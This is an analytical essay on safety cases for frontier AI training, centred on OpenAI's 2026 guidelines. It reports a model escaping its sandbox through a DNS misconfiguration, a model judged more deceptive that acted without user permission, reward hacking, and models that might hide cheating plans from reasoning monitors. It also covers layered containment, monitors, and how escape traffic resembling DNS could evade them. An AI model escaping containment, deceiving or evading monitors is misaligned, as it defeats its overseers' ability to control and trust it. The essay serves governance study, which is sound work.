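On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training escaped its restricted environment and reached the internet. Eight days later, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, rewards success.

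OpenAI called a true safety case an "aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework to codify its practices, and it offered the guidelines as a first list of what the documentation should cover. The technical items on that list are alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training here mostly means not rewarding the wrong behaviour. A model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grader rewards the exploit, the model learns to repeat it. OpenAI wants both AI agents and people to look for flawed tasks, and graders to penalise exploits. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automatic graders should not see a model's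 written reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down, and people monitoring its reasoning would then miss the cheating.

For containment, OpenAI recommends using saved versions of the model in training to attack its own sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It also recommends keeping records of what agents did in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can rely on them later. The monitoring system should have high recall, which means catching nearly all of the misbehaviour it looks for, even if that produces false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

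A safety case could use all of this evidence, but it would have to add the claim that the steps had reduced the risk enough for this run to continue.

### Who reviews the safety case

The review process is the most distinctive part of the guidelines. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

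Clymer and colleagues had suggested something similar, a "risk case" that reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who devised risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's dissent report may be more practical, since its author has to find faults in an existing argument rather than construct a full opposing one.

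Three vetoes are much safer than one only if the three people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each would spot a bad safety case 70% of the time. If they judged independently, all three would miss it in 0.3³, or about 3%, of cases. If they all relied on the same faulty test report, they would tend to miss it together, in closer to 30% of cases. An offshore regulator reduces this risk by giving parts of the case to different specialists, none of whom works for the operator. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

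IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but depending on what the company rewards, it could also give them a reason to prefer one without awkward admissions.

The value of a dissent report depends on its author's willingness to dissent. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals were discouraging open discussion and that staff no longer knew what conduct the company allowed. OpenAI responded, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the researchers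 had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. An outsider can't settle the dispute from these two statements. A regulator could ask for better evidence, such as how many dissent reports had led to a change in a training run.

Outside the training team, internal oversight bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. The promised public disclosure covers investigations of serious misbehaviour after they end, so the public would learn most about safety arguments that had already failed. OpenAI says it will notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

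### What OpenAI said it was doing by November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. OpenAI divides its work on a model into three stages (research, use by its own employees, and release) and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one. During research, it assumes that the model may be misaligned and relies heavily on containment and monitoring. It now trains models without live internet access, while teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the system.

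OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would ask whether "may" means the review is optional, because a company is likely to skip an optional review when a launch is late, which is when the review would be most useful.

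There is some evidence that OpenAI's safety process can stop a model. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it was more deceptive than its predecessor and took actions without asking the user's permission. But thezvi notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described this as a normal business decision, made because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both supported cancelling the release, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. The 11-day halt to training after the September escape is better evidence, since OpenAI says the halt put it at a competitive disadvantage.

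These safety cases also differ in scope from the documents the law requires. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's framework for California and the EU applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally" where a model might get around oversight. An EU Model Report has to justify the risk of the finished model on the market, which a safety case for a training run would not do.

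California could probably enforce the guidelines only if OpenAI wrote them into that framework. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May but left its internal practices that go beyond the law in the separate Preparedness Framework.

### One risk in detail: escape during training

The September escape is a useful test of how far OpenAI's published material amounts to a safety case. In such a case, OpenAI would claim that a model in training is acceptably unlikely to act on the outside world. OpenAI argues that it has several layers of protection, and that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or alert somebody. Its evidence includes the attacks by its own models and its monitoring of what agents do.

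OpenAI disclosed the escape, which is contrary evidence. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the model got limited internet access through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that converts website names into network addresses. This disproves any claim that the sandbox had no way out. Repairing the DNS settings closes one route, but in a safety case OpenAI would also have to explain how it looked for others. It recommends attacking every service that a model could reach during training. To turn this into a hazard analysis, it would also need to list the services, work out what a model could do with each, and record which ones nobody had tested.

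The argument from layers also needs support. Suppose the sandbox fails to stop one escape attempt in 1,000, and the monitor misses one successful escape in 100. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 100,000 gets past both. But a trick that gets through the sandbox because it resembles ordinary network traffic, such as DNS requests, might fool the monitor for the same reason, and then the rate would be nearer one in 1,000. Over a training run with 50,000 attempts, the first rate gives a 39% chance of at least one unnoticed escape, while the second gives an average of about 50.

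OpenAI has also built a "Control Room", which can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. The time that matters for safety is longer:

total time = time to detect + time to decide + 35 seconds

If the monitor took two minutes to raise an alert, the engineer on call had ten minutes to respond, and the switch took 35 seconds, the model could act for 12 minutes and 35 seconds. Making the switch twice as fast would hardly change this. If the monitor missed the escape, the model could keep acting until somebody happened to notice. A safety case would therefore need evidence of how long the monitor and the engineer would take, and an estimate of what the model could do in that time.

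The acceptance criterion is the hardest part to find. OpenAI says it evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but a reviewer can't tell from that what would be insufficient. People disagree about what the limit should be. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. On that view, if the guarantee is hard to give, that is the laboratory's problem. Thezvi would tolerate some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but thinks the matter is quite different if the damage could be unlimited.

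Heelan's standard is close to what most industries owe their neighbours, though no operator can guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Thezvi's standard allows for failures, but it only works if the company can put an upper limit on the damage, which is difficult because an escaped model's behaviour is hard to constrain. Either standard would give a regulator something to test, whereas the word "sufficient" does not.

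### Apollo Research and the other outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, the assessors can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train.

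OpenAI says this work complements its safety cases. Apollo's part is the easiest to compare with one, because it begins with explicit claims. A team of six will spend four months assessing whether:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's controls;
- strong tests and red teaming don't elicit subversion;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

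These claims are specific enough that someone could show one to be false. The second and third depend partly on the fourth, because a clean record of tests and internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning. The list lacks the step from these claims to a conclusion about risk. Even if all four were true of the models Apollo examined, OpenAI would have to argue that they would remain true of the next version and that the remaining risk was low enough to proceed.

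Apollo will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

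Those are decent terms for a voluntary arrangement, although thezvi argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors also have a narrower role than a regulator, because they can report that a safety case is weak but OpenAI still decides whether the training run continues.

### The objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues wrote their critique before OpenAI published its guidelines, and aimed it mainly at the work of Clymer and colleagues and the research that followed. They doubt that what this research describes should be called a safety case. AI researchers justify safety cases partly by pointing to their use in aviation or nuclear power. If the researchers leave out the methods those industries use, the industries' record is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

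Feakins and colleagues first object that AI safety cases begin too late. Clymer and colleagues focused on whether to deploy a finished system, though they said their approach could be adapted to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because their makers made careful decisions throughout the design. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are one step among many, and it would not be enough to say that the test aircraft hadn't crashed.

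OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this, since they require the documentation during training. But they treat one stage of training by itself, and Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the argument this way. They criticise a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because choices at different stages affect one another. For example, Korbak and colleagues' letter describes how Korbak had been investigating why the written reasoning of models in OpenAI's Astra class had become harder to monitor. If the cause lay in an earlier decision about the model's design, a safety case for reinforcement learning might rely on monitoring that that decision had already weakened.

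Another complaint is that some authors connect claims directly to evidence, with no argument in between. The AI Security Institute's cyber template, for example, supports the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. If that evidence were a model's failure on a set of hacking exercises, the author would have to explain why the exercises resembled real targets, why the model wasn't underperforming, and why better tools wouldn't have changed the result. Even then, "no risk" would be far too strong, and a regulator could reject the claim without reading the test report.

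The critics also find too little of the hazard analysis that a safety case should rest on. OpenAI's guidelines do cover whether its account of residual risk is complete. Thezvi calls the full list of guidelines a good one to aspire to, but says "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern", presumably meaning that listing known dangers encourages people to treat the list as complete. He doesn't think meeting every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

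Developers can fairly reply that nobody has mature methods for making safety cases for AI. OpenAI says they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, said in 2024 that the methodology was at an early stage and that researchers did not know how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They recommended that companies start writing safety cases anyway and share what they learned.

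Immature science is a good reason not to expect a defensible figure for the yearly probability of a catastrophe. It is a much weaker excuse for leaving out the reasoning that links a test to a claim, or for not writing down how much risk the company will take, because those omissions don't come from immature science. And where the law requires a company to demonstrate safety, immature methods count against the company. An offshore inspector would not accept a safety case from an operator that could not identify its main hazards, even if those hazards were difficult to identify.

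### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI has since moved closer to accepting, at least in principle, a duty to demonstrate safety. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before building systems beyond agreed capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

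They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a whole text the probability P, and the text consists of N pieces, then

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces.

Under this formula, companies would struggle to share a threshold because perplexity depends on how many pieces their software splits the text into. Suppose two models give the same text the same probability, 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. One company's software splits the text into 1,000 pieces and reports a perplexity of 10. The other's splits it into 1,250 pieces and reports 6.3. The second model looks considerably better, although both predicted the text equally well. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a text and a common unit,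 but they would have to let somebody check the calculation.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories are hard to compare. He also concedes that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's published figures for its own models come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

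The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI said that the international standards it proposed separately would not automatically create licensing, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A company could then have a duty to demonstrate safety, but nobody would have the authority to find its demonstration inadequate. Florida's attorney general has gone much further and asked for a court order halting the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails that a third party has approved. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body for early 2027.

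The table shows what each of the most recent documents offers a reviewer assessing the risk that a model escapes or subverts its developer's controls. Apollo has not yet reported, so its column describes a plan.

| Feature | OpenAI's September guidelines | OpenAI's November post | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Left to the safety case for each run | The combined protections are sufficient | Four claims about subversion |
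| Argument | Training, containment and monitoring each reduce the risk | If one layer fails, another can limit the harm | Checks for incentives, attempts and detectability |
| Evidence | Dataset reviews, stress tests, red teaming and protected records | Red teaming by OpenAI's own models, and an account of the September escape | Training data, flagged behaviour and Apollo's own tests |
| Acceptance criterion | Blocking thresholds for some measurements, then the judgement of senior leaders | "Sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access | Whether the four claims hold |
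| Hazard analysis | Attacks on every service a model could touch, and an account of residual risk | Different protections at each of three stages | Subversion only |
| Independent review | Auditors can check the safety case | An internal group may review decisions and a board committee oversees them | Apollo is independent, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Who can stop the model | Any one of several senior leaders | OpenAI, at the review before each stage | OpenAI |

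## Is a safety case better evidence, or only a longer document?

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to learn from industries that have written safety cases for decades, but some of those safety cases were very bad. Britain's Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft in 2005, and the next year a fire on a Nimrod killed all 14 people aboard.

### The Nimrod safety case

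The aircraft Nimrod XV230 was flying over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when fuel met a hot duct and ignited. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. Engineers had created the danger over twenty years by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding equipment to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling gear in about 1989.

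The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a ministry project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a fire caused by the hot duct.

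The people responsible for checking this work did not do so. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that QinetiQ signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

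Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Because people had already assumed the conclusion, drawing up the safety case became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". He believed that people using proper skill and care would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The Nimrod suggests that independent assessors and a duty to record bad news are not enough to make a safety case reliable. The aircraft had an independent adviser, and BAE Systems had recorded hazard H73 as unresolved, but neither helped because nobody with the power to ground the aircraft read the entry and insisted on an answer. An assessor needs a duty to read the evidence and the authority to refuse the case, and an open hazard needs to block approval until somebody resolves it.

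A review after incidents might have done more. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning. A rule that reopened every related hazard after such a failure would have made the project team review H73 again 22 months before the fire.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and renaming them "Risk Cases" to stop authors from assuming the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but not the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK MAA, the military aviation regulator that the government set up in response.

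A sceptic can fairly reply that almost any method would have worked if skilled people had applied it with care. A better test is how a method performs when staff are busy and have already made up their minds. By Haddon-Cave's own account, military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" under those conditions because they gave people a false sense of security.

These problems also occurred outside the military. When Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Weits and Stanghellini (2019), in *Misuse of safety cases*, report that people on railway signalling projects treat producing the safety case as if it were the whole of safety management. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, according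 to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Haddon-Cave suspected that some consultants added pages to justify their invoices.

### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task of writing a safety case invites bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defined a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People making such an argument tend to notice evidence that supports it and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Even an honest engineer may decide that a failed test was badly set up and run it again, but never think of rerunning a test that the system passed.

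Suppose an unsafe system has a 50% chance of passing each independent test. If the developer runs ten tests and reports ten passes, the reader should be impressed, since an unsafe system would manage that only about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the developer ran 20 tests and left out the failures, calling those tests flawed, the reader could see the same ten passes, even though an unsafe system would pass at least ten of the 20 about 59% of the time.

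A duty to report every test, including discarded tests and the reasons for discarding them, directly addresses selective reporting. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring developers to include all relevant evaluation results. A reporting duty works less well when a developer never ran a test that might have gone badly, because there is no result to report. Closing that gap takes a reviewer who can identify the missing test and demand it.

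Leveson prefers regulation that prescribes what companies must do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 post to an engineers' mailing list, she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, since the company doesn't select what to show the regulator. She is right about the selection, but bias can still enter in other ways. Whoever wrote the process may have overlooked the same hazards as the company, and engineers still have to judge whether a result counts as a pass.

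A reply on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to assessors who require safety cases. Its author had seen no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. This is one practitioner's impression of assessors, whereas Leveson worries mostly about bias in the people who write safety cases.

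Peter Wilkinson, who spent ten years at HSE and later designed Australia's offshore regulator, answered Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted her point about confirmation bias and said it was why Britain and Australia rely so heavily on a regulator to challenge each case. He also thought her recommendations were sensible but said mature regimes had already adopted most of them. Wilkinson helped build two of those regimes, so he knows them well but is hardly neutral.

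Written dissent is another answer, and OpenAI now asks for it in its guidelines for training runs. But Haddon-Cave recounts that Tim Kelly, one of the researchers behind Goal Structuring Notation, complained in 2008 that the skills needed to criticise a safety case were too often missing. A dissenter without those skills would add to the documentation but do little to challenge the safety case.

### Steinzor on bringing safety cases to America

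The Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010 made British methods attractive to American officials. The presidential commission on the spill recommended something similar to North Sea safety cases, in addition to stronger fixed rules, in a passage quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued against importing the British approach in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011).

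One of her concerns was secrecy. Only company officials, regulators and sometimes workers' representatives may see the whole of a British offshore safety case. Journalists, neighbours and rival experts can't look for mistakes, so the public has to trust the regulator to find them. A legislature could require a redacted public version, but companies might then write less candidly. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office gets a full report and everyone else gets at most a summary, so much of her objection still applies.

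She also doubted that safety cases would work without the regulatory culture around them, a criticism that *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists among the main ones in the field. Staffing figures from that time support her. Britain had about one inspector for every three offshore installations and the United States had one for every 56, roughly a 19-fold difference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). Wilkinson thought that British and Australian regulators also had higher status and pay than American ones.

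An AI regulator would also need many reviewers. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each release needs a safety case that takes five specialists two months to review. That is 400 months of work a year, or about 33 full-time specialists, not counting laboratory visits or appeals. The regulator would have to compete with developers for the same small group of people, probably while offering lower pay. Without enough specialists, it would have to delay releases or approve documents it had not properly read, as QinetiQ did.

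Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency, either. The Hazards Forum article says different inspectors assessing the same offshore installation at different times reach different conclusions. Inspectors of AI systems would have fewer shared standards and would probably disagree more.

Another American objection is that companies set their own limits on the risk to their workers. This matters less in Britain than it might, because the regulator has moved away from cost-benefit calculations and increasingly uses good industry practice to judge whether a company has done enough. Frontier AI has little settled good practice, so a developer would have much more freedom to choose a limit it already met.

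Andrew Hopkins, an Australian expert on industrial accidents, thought the regime was a better fit. He argued in a discussion paper that offshore safety cases could pass the cost-benefit test that American law applies to new regulations. Passing that test would make them lawful and affordable, but regulators would still need the inspectors.

### Greenblatt's alternative: risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies a version of Leveson's objection to AI in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will make them worse at noticing that it isn't. He thinks the problem is worse in AI because a company that could not write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway. If the safety case can't stop the release, it has little use except to make the company look responsible.

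He would have companies publish risk reports. A risk report would gather all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at the company, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and dangers that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts would check the redactions and comment on the danger, and ideally outsiders working inside the company would write the report.

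For the chatbot in the earlier example, a risk report would state that 1,000 attacks failed, that all of them were in English, and that nobody tested the monitor against attacks that beat the model. It might also quote an engineer who thought the release was premature. Such a report would be much more useful than a polished argument that left these things out.

Greenblatt considers the reply that developers should have to justify going ahead. If the evidence is thin, a safety case ends with "the company can't show that this is safe", which sounds like a reason to stop, while a risk report may end with "nobody has found compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and he doubts that the public would act on learning that a safety case was poorly done.

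He is probably right about companies that judge their own safety cases. If a regulator has the power to refuse release, a company has even more reason to present its evidence favourably, but it can no longer publish a weak case and release the model anyway.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because the people who write it collect evidence about risk throughout development. They take his complaint to be about badly done safety cases. Their reply is fair but limited, because the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be a proper one.

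Greenblatt suggests that a developer might include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it. A risk report without a safety case, however accurate, would not meet a duty to demonstrate that the risk was acceptable.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), three University of York researchers who work on safety cases, concede in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that the empirical evidence is weak. They add that the evidence for most safety activities is also weak, so the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives.

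In the main study they discuss, written for NASA in 2017, Rinehart and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. The practitioners were often positive about safety cases, but people who have spent years writing them are likely to think they are worthwhile. Reports on successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, amount to detailed anecdotes, because nobody knows how those projects would have gone without a safety case.

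HSE commissioned a literature review from the consultancy Vectra in 2003. As Wilkinson quotes it, the review found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations so systematically. The evidence on safety culture was mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings cover steps that should lead to fewer accidents, but not the number of accidents itself.

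Both sides have also cited accident rates. William Reilly, who co-chaired the American commission, said the fatality rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times the North Sea's, according to OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*. Leveson claimed the opposite for the offshore industry, writing that some industries with safety cases had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support her claim.

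Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. The Gulf and the North Sea differ in their platforms, companies, inspectors and working conditions, any of which could affect the death rate. The British statistics that Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Britain also changed its offshore regulator after Piper Alpha, which could also have affected safety. A company can reduce falls on the stairs without making an explosion less likely, and Wilkinson warns that ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a major disaster.

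Major accidents are also too rare for simple statistics to show whether safety cases work. Suppose a country has one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. Over 20 years, it would have about a 37% chance of no accidents with safety cases and 14% without them, so a clean record would be only modest evidence that they worked. Even with safety cases, it would have a 26% chance of two or more accidents, and critics would then conclude that safety cases had failed.

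A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, would need roughly this many years of records under each regime:

T = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the yearly accident rates without and with safety cases. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, T is about 470 years. Pooling data from ten similar countries would cut that to 47 years, but ten similar countries may be hard to find.

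Habli and colleagues therefore want to study the intermediate steps as well. In one proposed design, some engineers would write a structured safety case for aircraft software, others would keep only a detailed hazard log, and others would produce the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would assess how well each group understood how the software could fail, then count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest it is plausible that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for familiar software, such as a wheel-braking system, but would reduce accidents for an aircraft that taxis itself. That result would support using safety cases for frontier AI, which is newer still. They acknowledge that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

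The remedies for bad safety cases are no better tested. Habli and colleagues cite no controlled comparison of cases with and without independent assessors, written dissent, a duty to report contrary evidence, or a review after incidents. Offshore regulators have used outside challenge and periodic review for decades, which shows that both are workable. OpenAI's dissent reports are too new to have a similar record.

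### Standards, tests and audits

The alternatives face many of the same difficulties. The table compares them with a safety case that needs a regulator's acceptance.

| Approach | Hazards nobody has listed | Room to select favourable evidence | Work for the regulator's staff | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case with acceptance | The developer has to look for them | Considerable, unless the law requires all results | Challenge a different argument each time | The law in general terms, and the developer in detail |
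| Fixed technical standards | Missed until somebody updates the standard | Little | Write the rules, keep them current and check compliance | Whoever writes the standard |
| Regulator-run testing | Found only if the testers think to look | Little | Design, run and interpret tests | The regulator, when it sets the pass mark |
| Disclosure with audit | Depends on what the developer investigates | Considerable, though less if auditors see the raw records | Less, if private auditors are competent | Usually the developer |

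Fixed standards suit machines that are alike and change slowly. Leveson compared safety cases with the rules for American nuclear submarines, but Wilkinson thought this a poor comparison, because one navy runs a few classes of submarine while many companies run offshore installations that are nearly all different. He said rule-makers could never have kept up with offshore technology. They would find it harder to keep up with AI. Still, some parts of a developer's work, such as keeping test logs or protecting model weights from theft, are stable enough for fixed rules, and an inspector can check those without assessing a long argument.

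Regulator-run testing is the best protection against selective reporting, and government testers can be good at it, as the UK AI Security Institute showed with GPT-5.3-Codex. But a regulator that tests a model needs computing power and skilled attackers, and it learns only about the attacks it tried. Someone still has to explain why passing those tests means the model is safe enough to release.

Illinois has chosen the least disruptive approach, disclosure with audit. Its auditors could still end up only checking paperwork, as Cullen heard that rail auditors did.

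A legislature can combine safety cases with other approaches. Cullen wanted fixed rules as well as safety cases after Piper Alpha, and the American commission recommended both after Deepwater Horizon. An AI regulator could require certain safeguards outright, test some of the developer's claims itself, and ask for a safety case that connects the results to a decision. The regulator would then depend less on the developer's account, but it would need more expert staff than it would for any of these approaches alone.

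### How much risk is too much?

Fixed standards, tests and safety cases all need somebody to decide how much risk to accept. The offshore industry's upper limit on risk applies to workers, who have taken the job and are paid for it, but many of the people at risk from a frontier model will never have used it.

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt suggests that a demanding safety case might have to show that an AI company's total risk of causing human extinction or something comparably bad, over its lifetime, was below 0.25%. If the company released 20 major models and divided that allowance equally, each model's share would be 1 in 8,000. If six companies each used their full allowance, the total risk would be about 1.5%. A regulator that reviewed one model at a time could approve every application and still allow a total risk it would have rejected.

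No test can measure such a probability, so the estimate would have to come from experts, who disagree widely. A regulator could set more practical limits for particular dangers, such as the number of usable weapon instructions a chatbot may give out in a month. It would still have to justify those limits to people who get no benefit from the chatbot, and elected politicians should arguably set them, rather than a safety engineer or the company selling the model.

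## What can documentation prove about safety governance?

Most frontier AI laws give regulators a developer's documents but no safety case. Regulators can learn a lot from these documents about how a developer says it manages risk, but much less about whether it actually manages risk that way. Several groups of researchers have measured how complete the documents are.

### How complete published documents are

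The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covers ordinary model cards, most of them from people and companies that don't develop frontier models. It examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search for the usual sections found training in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

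A keyword search can show that a model card has a section, but not that anyone thought about it. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, about 85% seemed to contain text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. The group also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models, and if documentation makes people more willing to use a model, its accuracy matters.

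Large developers still leave many gaps in what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 items, from training data to what happens after release. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to the index itself, because the team changed the items and set stricter standards for several of them (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those the team contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

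Companies usually disclosed test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

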